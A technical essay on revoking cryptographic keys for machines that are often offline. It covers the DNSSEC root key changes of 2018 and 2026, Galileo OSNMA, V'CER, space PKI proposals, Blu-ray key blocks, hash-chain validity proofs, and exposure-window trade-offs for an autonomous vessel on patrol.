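ICANN, which manages the root zone, first signed the zone in 2010 and planned to replace the key in October 2017. In the months before, engineers began to collect a new signal, in which resolvers report to the root servers which keys they trust. Wessels and Arends (2026), who work for Verisign and ICANN, describe these early signals as noisy. Some resolvers reported keys that the root zone had never used, and others seemed to have the new key at one moment and not the next, possibly because several resolvers shared an address. ICANN postponed the change by a year and used the time to contact software makers and operators who had not updated.

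The change took place on 11 October 2018 with few disruptions. *Analyzing the KSK Roll* (Huston, 2018) reproduces a chart of the old signature disappearing from resolvers' stored copies over the following 48 hours. So even among well-connected machines, a change at the root took two days to spread.

### The change of 11 October 2026

ICANN originally planned to replace the key every three years. The pandemic prevented the in-person ceremonies at which staff handle the private key. Engineers generated a new key in 2023 but abandoned it because the secure hardware protecting it was nearing the end of its support, so the 2018 key stayed in use for eight years.

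Its successor, KSK-2024, entered the root zone on 11 January 2025. Resolvers following RFC 5011 could trust it from 10 February 2025, and it was due to start signing on 11 October 2026, according to a timeline presented at DNS-OARC, a forum for people who run name servers. The change was easy because operators had 21 months' notice, the signature algorithm stayed the same, and both keys remained valid throughout.

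In the resolvers' own reports, the share with the new key jumped 30 days after publication, as the procedure predicts, and Wessels and Arends put it above 95% after some 500 days. In *Rolling the Root Key*, Geoff Huston (2026), chief scientist at APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, points out two limits of these reports. They cover only the resolvers that send them, and they count resolvers instead of people, so a resolver on a laptop with one user counts as much as a server with millions.

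Huston tried to count the users whose resolvers trust the new key. His team places advertisements that make users' browsers look up special test names. One name should resolve only if the user's resolver trusts the new key, and another only if it does not. In April 2026, among users whose resolvers check signatures, 12% appeared to have resolvers that trust the new key and 7% appeared not to. The results for the rest were unclear. Resolvers that check signatures serve about 35% of internet users, so the 7% would be roughly 2.5% of all internet users.

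He did not trust this result. The test relies on an error message that DNS software treats as a reason to try another resolver, so one resolver that doesn't support the test can spoil the result. Adding a fourth name to the test had also changed the share of users who appeared to have the new key, which had been 17% before. "We just don't know," he concluded, and he did not expect better data before October.

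ICANN made the switch as scheduled. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) reports that on 15 October ICANN announced that the change was complete and that it was assessing some affected systems it had heard about. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, from a German newsletter on domain names, reported no known major disruption in the first days. If one internet user in 40 had lost the ability to look up names, somebody would almost certainly have noticed. Most of Huston's "not trusted" answers were therefore probably false alarms, as he had suspected.

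The reported failures were mostly on equipment whose makers or owners had not kept its keys up to date. Domain Brief describes a post by an administrator of mail servers on Ubuntu 22.04 or older, where signed names had stopped resolving and emails were stuck. Niiranen (2026), in *ASUS missed the key*, investigated his own ASUS router, whose latest official firmware, released on 31 August 2026, contained only the old key. On 12 October Reddit's main page loaded, but its images, which come from other addresses, did not. Lookups through Cloudflare or Google worked, and so did the router's own lookups when he turned off its signature check.

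Niiranen tested one router with signature checking turned on, and he found no reliable count of affected customers. The router never took part in the procedure that StJohns describes, because its DNS software gets new root keys only from the manufacturer's updates, and this manufacturer had not included the key in 21 months. Root.cz's *Výměna kořenového klíče v DNS proběhne 11. října, otestujte své resolvery* warns that even a resolver that follows the procedure may lose the key it has learned if a migration or an update wipes its stored state.

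Users reported two kinds of repair. The owner of another brand of router installed the new key, and an owner of a different ASUS model got validation working by adding the key to a separate copy of the DNS software. A customer of an American internet provider turned off signature checks and could browse again, although nobody confirmed that the missing key had caused that fault.

Large operators turn checks off too. On 3 July 2026 the registry for .al, Albania's domain, withdrew its old key while the root zone still pointed to it, and resolvers that checked signatures rejected every .al name. Cloudflare's *A broken DNSSEC rollover took down .AL* reports that after three hours the company stopped checking .al signatures on its public resolver. This restored service, but the resolver could no longer detect a forged .al answer. Two hours later the registry had the pointer removed from the root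 zone, and .al was still unsigned when Cloudflare published its account. Operators presumably disable checks because they see the outage and don't see any forgery. A thief could exploit this by disrupting a key change until somebody disables the checks.

### Keys that survive their revocation

ICANN stopped signing with the old key in October 2026 but did not revoke it, so resolvers still accept its signature, as Microsoft's servers did with the key from 2016. ICANN plans to publish the revoke flag on 11 January 2027. A thief with a copy of the old key could use it until then, and possibly for much longer on some machines.

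The key from before 2018 shows how long that can be. ICANN revoked it in 2019, yet Wessels and Arends find that about 3.5% of the resolvers that send reports still trust it. Huston suggests that software packages may still include it. RFC 5011 would allow such a copy to survive, because under its rules a key remains valid when it is missing from the published key set. The owner has to publish the key, marked as revoked, for at least 30 days and may then remove it. A resolver first switched on after that, with the old key preinstalled, finds the key missing and continues to trust it.

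A vessel could end up in the same state. If shore publishes the flag on day 10 and removes it on day 40, a vessel that reconnects on day 60 never receives it and goes on trusting the stolen root key, even though its link to shore works. Shore can prevent this just by publishing the flag for longer than any vessel could be away, but the 30-day minimum does not ensure that it will.

Operators are also unlikely to discover by accident that a resolver has kept a revoked key, because it still works normally for its users. It would also accept answers forged by someone who had stolen that key. If a resolver lacks the new key, however, it rejects genuine answers and its users complain within days. The smooth week in October is therefore weak evidence of how many machines will drop the old key in January.

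### Why a planned change is the easier test

Champika (2026) told network operators in *Root Zone KSK Rollover* that "planned maintenance is safer than emergency replacement." In a planned change, the old key is still trustworthy, so machines can trust a new key that it signs. The owner picks the date and can postpone it, as ICANN did in 2017. Nearly all the machines are in contact every day, and their owners can repair the few that fail.

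If someone steals the root key, machines can't tell whether a successor signed only with that key came from the owner or the thief, and their 30-day wait before trusting it also gives the thief 30 days. The owner needs a second key that the machines already trust. The root zone has had such a key only some of the time. From February 2025 until the planned revocation in January 2027, resolvers that followed the procedure hold two valid keys, and ICANN could recover from the theft of either. After that, they will hold only KSK-2024 until they have accepted its successor, which ICANN intends to generate in 2027, according to Domain Brief. If someone stole KSK-2024 in the meantime, operators would have to replace the key on every resolver by hand or by software update, and Niiranen's router had gone 21 months without such an update.

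The owner has to install a second root key on the vessel before departure. If the first is stolen, the vessel can then verify its replacement by a signature the thief can't produce, but it will keep obeying commands signed with the stolen key until the revocation reaches it.

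## How can a revocation notice reach a machine without a live link?

A revocation notice can travel by any route, because the vessel checks the authority's signature on it and does not have to trust whoever delivers it. A fishing boat or a rival navy could carry the notice, and the vessel would reject it if the text had been altered. Any courier can still withhold it, so the owner needs several routes, or some way for the vessel to detect that a notice is missing.

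### From machine to machine

If shore cannot reach the vessel, another vessel that left port later might be able to deliver the notice. In *V'CER*, Koisser, Tsudik and colleagues (2022) designed a way to relay revocations like this through networks of small devices that often sleep or move out of range. It relies on hashes, which are short numbers computed from files, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash.

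1. The authority hashes every valid certificate and places the result at the bottom of a binary tree, in a position that the hash itself determines. Each point higher up holds the hash of the two points below it, so the hash at the top depends on every certificate in the tree.
2. Each certificate holder keeps a proof, which consists of the neighbouring hashes on the way from its certificate to the top. A verifier hashes the certificate, combines the result with the neighbours one at a time, and compares the outcome with the top hash.
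3. To revoke a certificate, the authority removes it from the tree. This changes the top hash, and the holder's old proof no longer leads to it.
4. The authority signs a dated summary of the current top hashes and sends it to whichever machines it can reach.
5. When two machines meet, they compare summaries. The one with the older summary asks for the hashes that have changed and checks them against the authority's signature.

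This structure, called a sparse Merkle tree, records valid certificates instead of revoked ones. A thief gains nothing by withholding revocation notices, because he has to prove that his certificate is still in the tree. But his old proof still works on a verifier with an old top hash. If the vessel has had no contact since day 0, it accepts the thief's proof on day 20. If it received a newer top hash on day 15 from a fleet vessel that had left port on day 12, it rejects the proof.

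Koisser and colleagues' scheme requires little storage or data transfer. It sorts the certificates into 52 trees by week of expiry, so that a change in one tree doesn't change the others. A machine stores the 52 top hashes, which take about 1.7 kB, and needs less than 3 kB in total for a network with a million certificates. The summary takes 50 bytes and its signature another 64. In their example, one machine updates another by sending about 470 bytes.

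Removing a certificate from a tree means the valid certificates left in it need new proofs. Holders can often repair their proofs without the authority, either by copying the changed hashes from another machine's current proof or by getting help from one of the machines that store a whole level of each tree.

In a simulation of four weeks with up to a million machines, each machine met five others an hour at random. When half the machines missed each update from the authority, over 93% of the machines that missed one repaired their proofs without contacting the authority. They did so after meeting about ten up-to-date machines on average. For a million machines, the authority's daily update averaged 179 kB, and each machine exchanged about 82 kB a week with others.

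The team also ran V'CER on OPS-SAT, an experimental European Space Agency satellite with fewer than six ground contacts a day, each under ten minutes. Checking a proof on board took 0.23 seconds and processing 20 updates took 4.5 seconds, which would be fast enough for a machine that receives a few orders a day. The test included only two other devices, both small computers on the ground, so the evidence about how notices spread comes from the simulation.

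Five meetings an hour is far more than a vessel on patrol can expect. If it meets other machines at random, λ times a day, and a fraction *f* of them carry the notice, its average wait is

1/(λ*f*) days.

A machine that meets five others an hour, half of them informed, waits an average of 24 minutes for the notice. A vessel that meets one other every ten days, with the same share informed, waits an average of 20 days. The two-day limit on freshness proofs would have shut the thief out long before then. Passing notices between machines is still worth adding to that limit, because it takes few resources and sometimes works sooner.

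Koisser and colleagues assume that an attacker acts locally and cannot block all communication at once. To stop the notice from reaching the vessel, the thief would then have to keep away every machine carrying it, which is harder than jamming one shore station. On an empty stretch of sea, however, the vessel may not meet any such machine, even if the thief does nothing.

### Planned contact in space

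Spacecraft are often out of contact too, but their operators can calculate when contact will resume. *KeySpace*, by Smailes, Birnbach and colleagues, argues that space networks can use the internet's revocation lists and status queries with small changes, as long as each part of the network has its own authority. Machines would not need to pass revocations along in chance meetings. In this design, the central authority on Earth sends a signed message about each revocation to subordinate authorities, such as one among the satellites around Mars. A spacecraft near Mars then queries the authority there.

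In a simulation with 140 satellites around Earth, the Moon and Mars, local authorities cut the average delay added by status queries by about 96% compared with a single authority on Earth. The simulation also measured how long after the authority revokes a key every machine in one part of the network is safe from the thief's messages. This time can be negative, because a message the thief sent from another planet before the revocation may arrive after the notice.

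| Arrangement | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient queries its local authority | −1.7 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Sender attaches the status (stapling) | 23 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Recipient queries, and half the messages on the relay links are lost | 45 minutes | 108 minutes |
| Same losses, with relays that drop messages from revoked keys and a variant of stapling | 12 minutes | 60 minutes |

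Stapling does worse on average because the thief can attach a status he obtained just before the revocation. The relays help because messages between planets have to pass through them, but they could not protect the vessel on patrol, since the thief transmits to it directly.

The simulated jammer never blocks a link completely, and the network resends each lost message until it arrives, so every notice eventually gets through. Smailes and colleagues mention that the Sun interrupts the link between Earth and Mars for two weeks every 26 months. During those weeks, an authority at Mars would still answer local queries without delay, but it would presumably keep confirming a revoked key as valid because the notice from Earth could not reach it.

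Koisser, Schwarzkopf and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about the internet's methods in *Efficient PKI Design for Secure Communication and Collaboration in Space Networks*. The European Space Agency funded their design, but it is not official agency policy. The design uses a simplified version of V'CER with one tree per satellite operator. They simulated 6,200 satellites, five operators and 33 ground stations, with 3% of the satellites missing each initial update. An ordinary revocation list reached 97% of the satellites in about 50 minutes, but the rest did not detect that their list was out of date until it expired after 24 hours. V'CER reached 96% in about 12 seconds, although a few satellites with poor ground contact took much longer.

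Most of this gain probably comes from satellites helping each other, not from the tree. In the researchers' tests, Let's Revoke, a much more compact kind of list, was no faster than ordinary lists. With either kind of list, a satellite that missed it got no help from its neighbours. But an authority signs ordinary lists too, so satellites could forward those just as safely, though this would add traffic.

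The two simulations therefore differ more in how they handle a missed notice than in how they handle certificates. In KeySpace the network resends the notice until it arrives, while in the other simulation a satellite that misses a list must wait for its old one to expire. An operator who can guarantee retransmission has little need of V'CER, but if satellites regularly miss messages, letting them forward notices would help, whatever the format.

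A newer proposal, *Toward Space-Based Public Key Systems* (Yasmin, Esteves-Verissimo and Shoker, 2026), would put the status server in orbit. In one version, authorities on the ground issue and revoke certificates, and satellites check them against a store of revocations in space. In the other, satellites also issue and revoke them. A satellite in low orbit may wait up to 24 hours to pass over the same ground station again, but a query to an authority 9,000 km away in a higher orbit would take about 60 milliseconds. That figure is calculated from signal travel time and leaves out queues and processing, and nobody has built such a system. By the same method, the existing alternative, a relay satellite that forwards the query to the ground, takes about half a second, a difference that hardly matters for a machine that checks a handful of orders.

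All these designs assume that the machine can sometimes exchange messages with someone. If the patrol plan includes one satellite contact, say on day 15, operators on shore can send the notice then, which shortens the exposure window from 50 days to 5.

### Listening without replying

Many machines that cannot or should not transmit can still receive signals. Receivers for Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, never transmit, but Galileo still has to notify them when it revokes a key. The keys are part of OSNMA, a service that lets receivers check whether navigation data really comes from Galileo. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Signal-in-Space Interface Control Document* (2022) sets out the procedure for notifying receivers of a revocation.

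Each receiver holds the top hash of a tree with 16 leaves, and it accepts a public key only if the key's proof leads to that hash. Galileo uses the matching private key to sign the starting value of a long chain of short-lived keys. The satellites authenticate their data with one short-lived key after another, and normally publish each key about 30 seconds after the data it protects. To revoke a public key, Galileo does the following:

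1. For at least two hours, the satellites broadcast the flags "don't use" and "public key revoked". They also send the new public key with its proof, and a new starting value signed with the new key.
2. Normal service resumes under the new key. The "revoked" flag stays on for at least another 22 hours, and receivers discard the old key.
3. The flags return to normal.

The channel is so slow that one satellite takes six and a half minutes to send a new public key of the smaller permitted size and its proof, but several satellites can send different pieces at the same time.

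A thief who steals the private key cannot introduce a successor of his own, however long he waits, because the top hash fixed every possible successor before the theft. Under the procedure for name servers, by contrast, the thief of one root key could get an isolated machine to trust his key C after 30 days.

A receiver that is off during those 24 hours misses the flag but can still learn of the change. Each new public key has a higher number than the last, and only the highest-numbered key is in force. The satellites repeat the current key for half an hour every six hours, so a receiver that comes back months later can pick it up the same day and drop the old one. Repeating the current state indefinitely is safer than announcing a change for a limited time. The vessel that reconnected after shore had taken down its revoke flag received no such repeat, and it went on trusting a stolen root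 key.

Galileo rehearsed a revocation on 13 December 2023, and the dataset *Galileo INAV data for OSNMA public key revocation exercise in December 2023* (2024) contains the signals a receiver in Madrid picked up. It records what the satellites sent, so it cannot show how many receivers handled the change correctly. The 2022 specification has since had at least one update, but EUSPA, the EU's space agency, describes the main change as new entries in a table of authentication sequences.

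Some changes still require a connection. Galileo's operators expect to replace the tree only rarely, typically after more than ten years, and receivers must then get the new top hash from a server. In emergencies that the normal procedures cannot handle, an alert message requires receivers to discard their keys, stop using OSNMA and contact the server. A vessel on patrol could discard its keys and stop using OSNMA, but it could not contact the server, so it would have no authenticated navigation data until it got home.

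Galileo's broadcast covers only Galileo's own keys, but a fleet owner could copy the method. Before departure, the owner would install the top hash of a tree of successor keys on the vessel. A shore station would then broadcast a signed statement of the current command key's number every day by long-range radio. The vessel could receive it without revealing its position. To block the notice, the thief would have to jam the broadcast wherever the vessel went.

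### Notices inside something the machine needs

A Blu-ray player may never connect to a network, so revocation notices reach it on the discs. Each protected disc carries a key block, which the player must process to get the key that decrypts the film. If someone extracts a player's secret keys, the licensing body can change the blocks on new discs so that those keys don't work. The keys still work on old discs, because nobody can change a block after the disc is pressed.

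These blocks use the subset-difference method, which Naor, Naor and Lotspiech published in 2001. It revokes the recipients of a message, not its sender. Suppose that 1,024 vessels share a secret key for encrypting orders, and an enemy captures three of them and reads their memory. Operators on shore want to broadcast a new shared key that only the other 1,021 can decrypt.

The method treats the vessels as the leaves of a binary tree with ten levels of branching. Take any branch of the tree and a smaller branch inside it. There is a key for that pair that every vessel in the larger branch can compute, except those in the smaller one. Shore picks a few such groups that together cover everyone but the captured vessels, and encrypts the new shared key once for each group. If the vessels have numbers from 0 to 1023 and the enemy has captured 5, 100 and 300, the broadcast needs five entries:

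| Larger branch | Smaller branch left out | Vessels that can decrypt the entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1023 | 0–511 | 512 |
| 256–511 | 300 | 255 |
| 0–255 | 0–127 | 128 |
| 0–63 | 5 | 63 |
| 64–127 | 100 | 63 |

The last column adds up to 1,021. With *r* captured vessels, the method never needs more than 2*r* − 1 entries, however large the fleet. Three captures therefore need at most five entries, and may need fewer if the captured vessels sit elsewhere in the tree.

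Each vessel belongs to about 4,000 possible groups, but it does not have to store a key for each. Before departure, shore gives every branch a random label. A one-way function derives labels from it for the two halves of the branch, then for their halves, and so on down to single vessels, and the group keys come from these labels. Ten branches of different sizes contain any given vessel. For each of them, the vessel stores the labels of the smaller branches that split off from its own path down the tree. It can work out everything below those points, but it cannot work back up to a label that would give it the key of a group that leaves it out. A branch with *k* levels below it contributes *k* labels, so the vessel stores

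1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55

labels, plus one for the case in which the enemy has captured nobody. At 16 bytes each, the 56 labels take up less than 1 kB.

A simpler method gives each branch one key and each vessel the 11 keys of the branches it belongs to. For the same three captures, its broadcast would need 22 entries instead of 5. The subset-difference method uses a little more memory to save transmission time, which is usually a good tradeoff for a machine with a slow radio.

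The scheme also suits machines that are out of contact for a long time, because the 56 labels never change. A vessel that has missed ten changes of the shared key can still decrypt the eleventh. The captured vessels gain nothing by pooling their labels.

Orders still need signatures with this method, because every vessel knows the shared key. A message encrypted with it could come from any of them, including one that has been captured without anyone on shore noticing yet. A vessel that has not received the broadcast also keeps using the old shared key, which the enemy knows.

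Shore can use the same idea for command keys by attaching the latest revocation list to every order. The vessel reads the list first, so it cannot accept an order from the commander without also receiving notice that the thief's key is revoked. On the patrol, the commander's order on day 13 would end the thief's access at once, even if the owner had set δ at 30 days. But the thief can attach an old list to his own orders, and the vessel will accept those orders until a genuine one arrives with the new list. This is less of a problem for Blu-ray because the publishers who make the discs want the notices delivered.

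### The freeze attack

In a freeze attack, an attacker withholds updates so that a machine keeps relying on outdated information. The attacker does not have to forge anything, because every message the machine has received carries a valid signature and was true when the authority signed it.

The vessel therefore cannot conclude that the key has not been revoked just because it has received no revocation notice. How the authority sends its notices determines what the vessel can infer when none arrives. Suppose the authority has sent five notices so far.

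| What the thief does | Unnumbered notices, sent only after a revocation | Numbered notices, sent only after a revocation | Numbered notices, due every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds notice 6 but lets 7 through | Vessel notices nothing | Vessel sees the gap | Vessel sees the gap |
| Replays notice 5 after notice 7 | Vessel may take it for the latest | Vessel rejects it | Vessel rejects it |
| Withholds everything from notice 6 on | Vessel notices nothing | Vessel notices nothing | Vessel notices after a day |

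Numbering the notices lets the machine detect gaps and reject replays, but it can't tell from the numbers alone that the thief is holding back the newest notice. To detect that, it needs the authority to send notices on a schedule, even when there is nothing to revoke. If each notice lists every revocation in force, a gap does no lasting harm, because notice 7 repeats the revocations in notice 6.

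V'CER and Galileo both send updates on a schedule. In V'CER, the authority can send a newly dated summary even when nothing has changed, so an isolated machine can eventually detect that its own is out of date. Galileo issues a new signed starting value at least once a day in normal operation, so a receiver with the correct date can detect an old recording. An attacker could still record the entire signal and replay it a little later. To rule this out, a receiver needs an outside time source accurate to between 30 and 300 seconds, according to *Galileo OSNMA* (Fernandez Hernandez, 2025).

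Silence is also only as informative as the link is reliable. Suppose that a daily notice gets through with probability *q* when nobody is interfering, independently each day. The probability of *d* silent days in a row is then

(1 − *q*)^*d*.

If *q* is 0.9, three silent days would happen by chance about once in a thousand times, so they are good evidence of interference or a broken receiver. The evidence is weaker in practice because real outages tend to last several days at a time. On the 60-day patrol nobody expects any contact, so *q* is zero and silence is not evidence of a problem.

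A vessel that detects that its revocation list is out of date still has to respond to the next order. Military units in the field face this problem when they form ad hoc networks, in which radios connect directly to each other without fixed stations. Koisser and colleagues surveyed earlier work and found that designs for these networks usually share the authority's role among the members. For revocation, the designs use ordinary lists, individual notices that members exchange, or short certificate lifetimes.

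For military ad hoc networks, Jormakka and Jormakka proposed a lower level of trust when the latest revocation list is missing, instead of simply accepting or refusing. With an out-of-date list, the vessel might obey an order to return to its home port by a route loaded in advance, but refuse one to enter foreign waters. It still could not tell the thief from the commander, but a mistake would do less damage. However, by jamming the lists, the thief could make the vessel refuse the commander's more serious orders. And if lists were due every day, a vessel with no contact would spend 59 of its 60 days at the lower level.

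## How far do short-lived credentials replace revocation?

A revocation notice works only if it reaches the vessel, but a certificate contains its end date and expires without any further message. Someone who steals a commander's key therefore can't keep it valid by jamming the radio. If certificates last only a day, the issuing authority can revoke the key by not issuing the next certificate.

### Rivest's case against revocation lists

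In *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* (1998), the cryptographer Ronald Rivest argued that most systems could do without such lists. He thought that whoever relies on a certificate should decide how recent the evidence of its validity must be, because they bear the loss if the certificate is bad. For example, a badge-checker at the door of a sensitive room may need evidence of employment that is at most a day old, which it can't get if the company publishes its revocation list weekly.

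Rivest also wanted the signer to supply the evidence, mainly for efficiency. The signer can query the authority as easily as the verifier can, and may be able to reuse the answer. The simplest evidence is a newly issued certificate. An employee fired yesterday can still show a month-old certificate to anyone who will accept it, but can't get a new one. When a vessel has no link, the signer has to supply the evidence, because the commander can reach the authority and the vessel can't.

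Rivest complained that an ordinary certificate means only that it is good until its end date unless you hear otherwise. He proposed one that is first guaranteed, then probably good, and finally expired. A verifier could accept a "probable" certificate when little is at stake and otherwise ask for a newer one. On the patrol, a certificate issued on day 10 might be guaranteed until day 11 and probable until day 17. On day 15, the vessel could accept an order to report its position but refuse one to leave its area.

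This scheme doesn't handle stolen keys well, because an authority can promise not to dismiss a commander for a week but can't promise that nobody will steal the key. Rivest therefore assigned reports of theft to separate agents, which he called suicide bureaus. The owner of a stolen key signs a "suicide note" with that same key, and any bureau that receives the note broadcasts it to the others. The signer's own bureau then stops issuing "certificates of health" for the key. These certificates are freshness proofs, stating that the bureau has received no evidence of theft. Rivest's design spares the verifier from downloading lists, but somebody with network access still has to collect and circulate the revocations.

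McDaniel and Rubin (2001), in *A response to “can we eliminate certificate revocation lists?”*, replied that the features inherent in lists have to be separated from the environments Rivest assumed. They concluded that lists are the most efficient way to distribute revocations in some of the three environments they analysed. Li and Feigenbaum, in *Nonmonotonicity, User Interfaces, and Risk Assessment in Certificate Revocation*, give a case where this is plausible. A company's internal web server checks the certificates of many employees and has a good connection, so having the server download one list is more efficient than having every employee fetch a proof. The vessel has only a handful of orders to check and no connection, so Rivest's arrangement suits it better.

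The two sides also disagreed about who bears the risk. Li and Feigenbaum report McDaniel and Rubin's objection that an online shopper has limited liability for a stolen card number, while the merchant stands to lose its reputation. Li and Feigenbaum answer that the merchant suffers much of that damage when the key is stolen, before any particular fraud, and that a merchant can't force customers to check anything. Even an insurer that covers the loss can only ask afterwards for proof that the customer followed its rules.

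On the patrol, the vessel's owner and anyone the vessel might harm bear the risk. Before departure, the owner can choose how old the evidence may be, but only the vessel can enforce that limit when an order arrives. Rivest's rule still applies with these roles divided between owner and vessel.

### One-day certificates for new orders

Suppose the commander gets a new one-day certificate each morning and attaches it to every order, instead of relying on one valid to day 60. The thief who copied the command key on day 9 can attach these certificates too, since they are not secret. On day 10 shore revokes the key, and the authority issues no more certificates for it. The last one expires by day 11, and the thief can no longer command anything, however long the vessel has been silent. The exposure window for new orders falls from 50 days to one.

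This works only if the authority releases the certificates one at a time. If it signed all 60 before departure and gave them to the commander, the thief could copy the whole set with the key, attach the certificate for day 40 on day 40, and the vessel would obey. Li and Feigenbaum want certificates to state their issue date separately from their start date, so that an authority can post-date a certificate and revoke it before it takes effect, but a vessel out of contact wouldn't learn of that revocation.

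A one-day certificate has the same effect on the thief as a one-day limit on the age of a freshness proof. The difference is that the authority sets the certificate's lifetime, *L*, while the owner sets the vessel's own limit, δ. The vessel can apply both. If shore revokes the key on day *r*, the thief's orders stop working no later than day

*r* + min(*L*, δ).

Both limits also shut out a slow courier, such as a boat that takes five days to come within range. For an order sent that way, the authority could instead issue a ten-day certificate that covers only that order, identified by its hash. Anyone who later stole the command key could deliver or withhold the order, but couldn't use its certificate for a different order. But the authority has to handle each slow order individually, and a thief who gets it to certify an order before the revocation has ten days to deliver that order.

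Short lifetimes also make it easy to suspend a commander during an investigation. APNIC explains that an authority must never take a certificate off its revocation list, though it technically could, and should instead issue a new one, preferably for a new key pair. Li and Feigenbaum advise against putting certificates on hold because it is hard to work out later when each one was valid. With one-day certificates, the authority can stop issuing them to the commander during the investigation and resume if the commander is cleared.

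Expiry does not distinguish the thief's past orders from the commander's. The commander's order on day 8 and the thief's on day 10 each came with a certificate that was valid at the time and has since expired. If the vessel makes contact on day 40, it needs to be told which one to drop.

Li and Feigenbaum noticed a similar problem with revocation lists. Authorities remove certificates from the list soon after they expire, so a verifier that reconnects late may never receive notice that a certificate it relied on was revoked. They suggest keeping revoked certificates on the list for a fixed period after expiry. For the patrol, that period must be longer than any vessel could be away. The list should also give the date of the theft if the owner knows it, since the thief may have sent orders before anyone revoked the key. The vessel could then check its log and cancel, for instance, the order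 to hold position off a foreign port. Even with one-day certificates, the owner still needs a revocation list so that vessels can find and cancel the thief's orders after they reconnect.

### Proving validity with a hash chain

One-day certificates require a new signature every day. Silvio Micali's *NOVOMODO* (*1st Annual PKI Research Workshop*) describes a way to sign once a year and then release one short number a day. The method uses a hash function *H*, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.

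1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority picks a random secret number *X*₀. It hashes this to get *X*₁, hashes *X*₁ to get *X*₂, and continues to *X*₃₆₅.
2. It puts *X*₃₆₅ in the certificate and signs it.
3. On day *i*, if the certificate is still valid, the authority releases *X*₃₆₅₋ᵢ.
4. A verifier hashes that number *i* times. If the result is *X*₃₆₅, the certificate was still valid on day *i*.
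5. To revoke the certificate, the authority stops releasing numbers.

Micali's numbers were 20 bytes long, and with the hash function SHA-256 they would be 32. Suppose the authority issues the commander's certificate on day 0 and the vessel receives nothing more until day 20, when the commander sends an order with *X*₃₄₅. The vessel hashes it 20 times, gets *X*₃₆₅, and accepts. It doesn't need the numbers it missed, because it can compute them all from this one.

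If shore revokes the key on day 10, after that day's number is released, the last number the thief can get is *X*₃₅₅. To give an order on day 11 he needs *X*₃₅₄, which he could compute only by reversing the hash function. If he attaches *X*₃₅₅ on day 20, the vessel hashes it 20 times and gets the wrong result. A separate date is unnecessary because the count of hashes gives the number's age, provided the vessel's clock is right. On day 20, a vessel that accepts proofs up to two days old would try 20, 19 and 18 hashes.

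The scheme depends on keeping *X*₀ secret, since anyone who has it can compute the whole chain. If the commander stored *X*₀ next to the command key, the thief could copy both on day 9 and keep proving the key valid for the rest of the patrol. Someone other than the commander therefore has to hold the chain and release the daily numbers.

*Scalable certificate validation and simplified PKI management*, a patent (Micali, 2014), also separates the "landlord", who signs the certificate, from the "tenant", who keeps it valid by releasing the numbers. A secure device generates the chain and gives the landlord only the last number. On the patrol, the authority could sign the commander's certificate before departure and lock its signing key away, while a duty office released the daily numbers. A thief who broke into the duty office could keep a dismissed commander's certificate valid, but he couldn't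 sign an order or certify a key of his own. He could do both if he stole the authority's signing key.

Micali compares his 20 bytes with about 256 for a typical OCSP reply. The saving is smaller now that common signatures take only 64 bytes, but it could grow again with ML-DSA, a standard signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, which needs at least 2,420 bytes per signature. Hash chains can also divide time more finely than by the day. One hash for each minute of a year comes to about half a million, and Micali reckoned that an ordinary computer could do a million in under a second. For a vessel, the time an order takes to arrive will normally be a tighter limit than the hashing.

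Each certificate also contains the hash of another secret number, *Y*₀, which the authority releases only if it revokes the certificate. Any courier can carry this number, and a vessel that receives it can reject the key at once. This is useful if the owner has set δ at ten days to allow for slow boats, because the vessel might otherwise keep accepting the thief's orders for most of that time. The thief can withhold *Y*₀, but he still loses access when his last daily number becomes too old.

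### How long can a plan run in silence?

The commander brings new evidence for an order, but nobody does so for the patrol plan because it is already on board. The owner can limit the plan's standing authority only by setting an end date or a maximum number of days without contact.

If the plan is valid for all 60 days, it runs for 50 days after the revocation on day 10. If it expires after 20 days without contact, it stops on day 20, only 10 days after the revocation. But the vessel then idles for the remaining 40 days, even if nobody has revoked anything.

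In general, suppose the mission requires the vessel to keep working through *S* days of silence. Shore may revoke its authority just after the last contact. The vessel can't know this, so it works for the full *S* days. **For standing authority, the worst-case exposure window therefore cannot be shorter than the silence the mission must tolerate.**

The table gives the consequences for a 60-day patrol with no contact. The average assumes that shore revokes the authority once, and is equally likely to do so at any time during the patrol.

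| Silence tolerated | Exposure if shore revokes on day 10 | Worst-case exposure | Average exposure | Days idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 0 | 5 days | 0.2 days | 55 |
| 10 days | 0 | 10 days | 0.8 days | 50 |
| 20 days | 10 days | 20 days | 3.3 days | 40 |
| 40 days | 30 days | 40 days | 13.3 days | 20 |
| 60 days | 50 days | 60 days | 30 days | 0 |

The worst-case exposure and the idle time add up to 60 days, so the owner can reduce one only by increasing the other. The average exposure falls faster than the worst case. Halving the tolerated silence from 40 days to 20 cuts the average to a quarter, because it halves both the chance that the vessel is still working when its authority is revoked and the average time it keeps working afterward.

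Li and Feigenbaum treat revocation as a way of managing risk, where requiring more recent evidence lowers the risk but costs more. The same reasoning gives a rough way to choose *S*. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each day of a revocation that makes the plan itself dangerous, and that a day of working under revoked authority does 50 times as much harm as a day of idling. The vessel should continue as long as the chance that such a revocation has already happened is below 1 in 51, which it reaches after about 20 silent days. If a day under revoked authority were 500 times as harmful as a day of idling, the vessel should stop after about two days.

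These inputs are invented, and an owner would struggle to estimate the real ones. The daily chance should count only cases such as a coup, not ordinary thefts of the command key. Coups are presumably rarer and more harmful, and there is little data on them.

The owner can ease the trade-off by scheduling contacts. Suppose the vessel connects every ten days and each contact renews its authority. Each renewal has to last 20 days for that authority to survive one missed contact. If the next contact succeeds, the vessel receives a revocation within ten days. If someone jams that contact, the vessel may keep operating on revoked authority for up to 20 days. Each further missed contact the owner wants to allow for adds ten days to the worst case.

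Different activities can also have different time limits. The owner might let the vessel keep its position and avoid collisions for the whole patrol, but have its permission to approach other ships lapse after five days. The rule still applies to each activity separately, so this helps only if the vessel can do without the dangerous activities for most of the patrol.

### Military key changes

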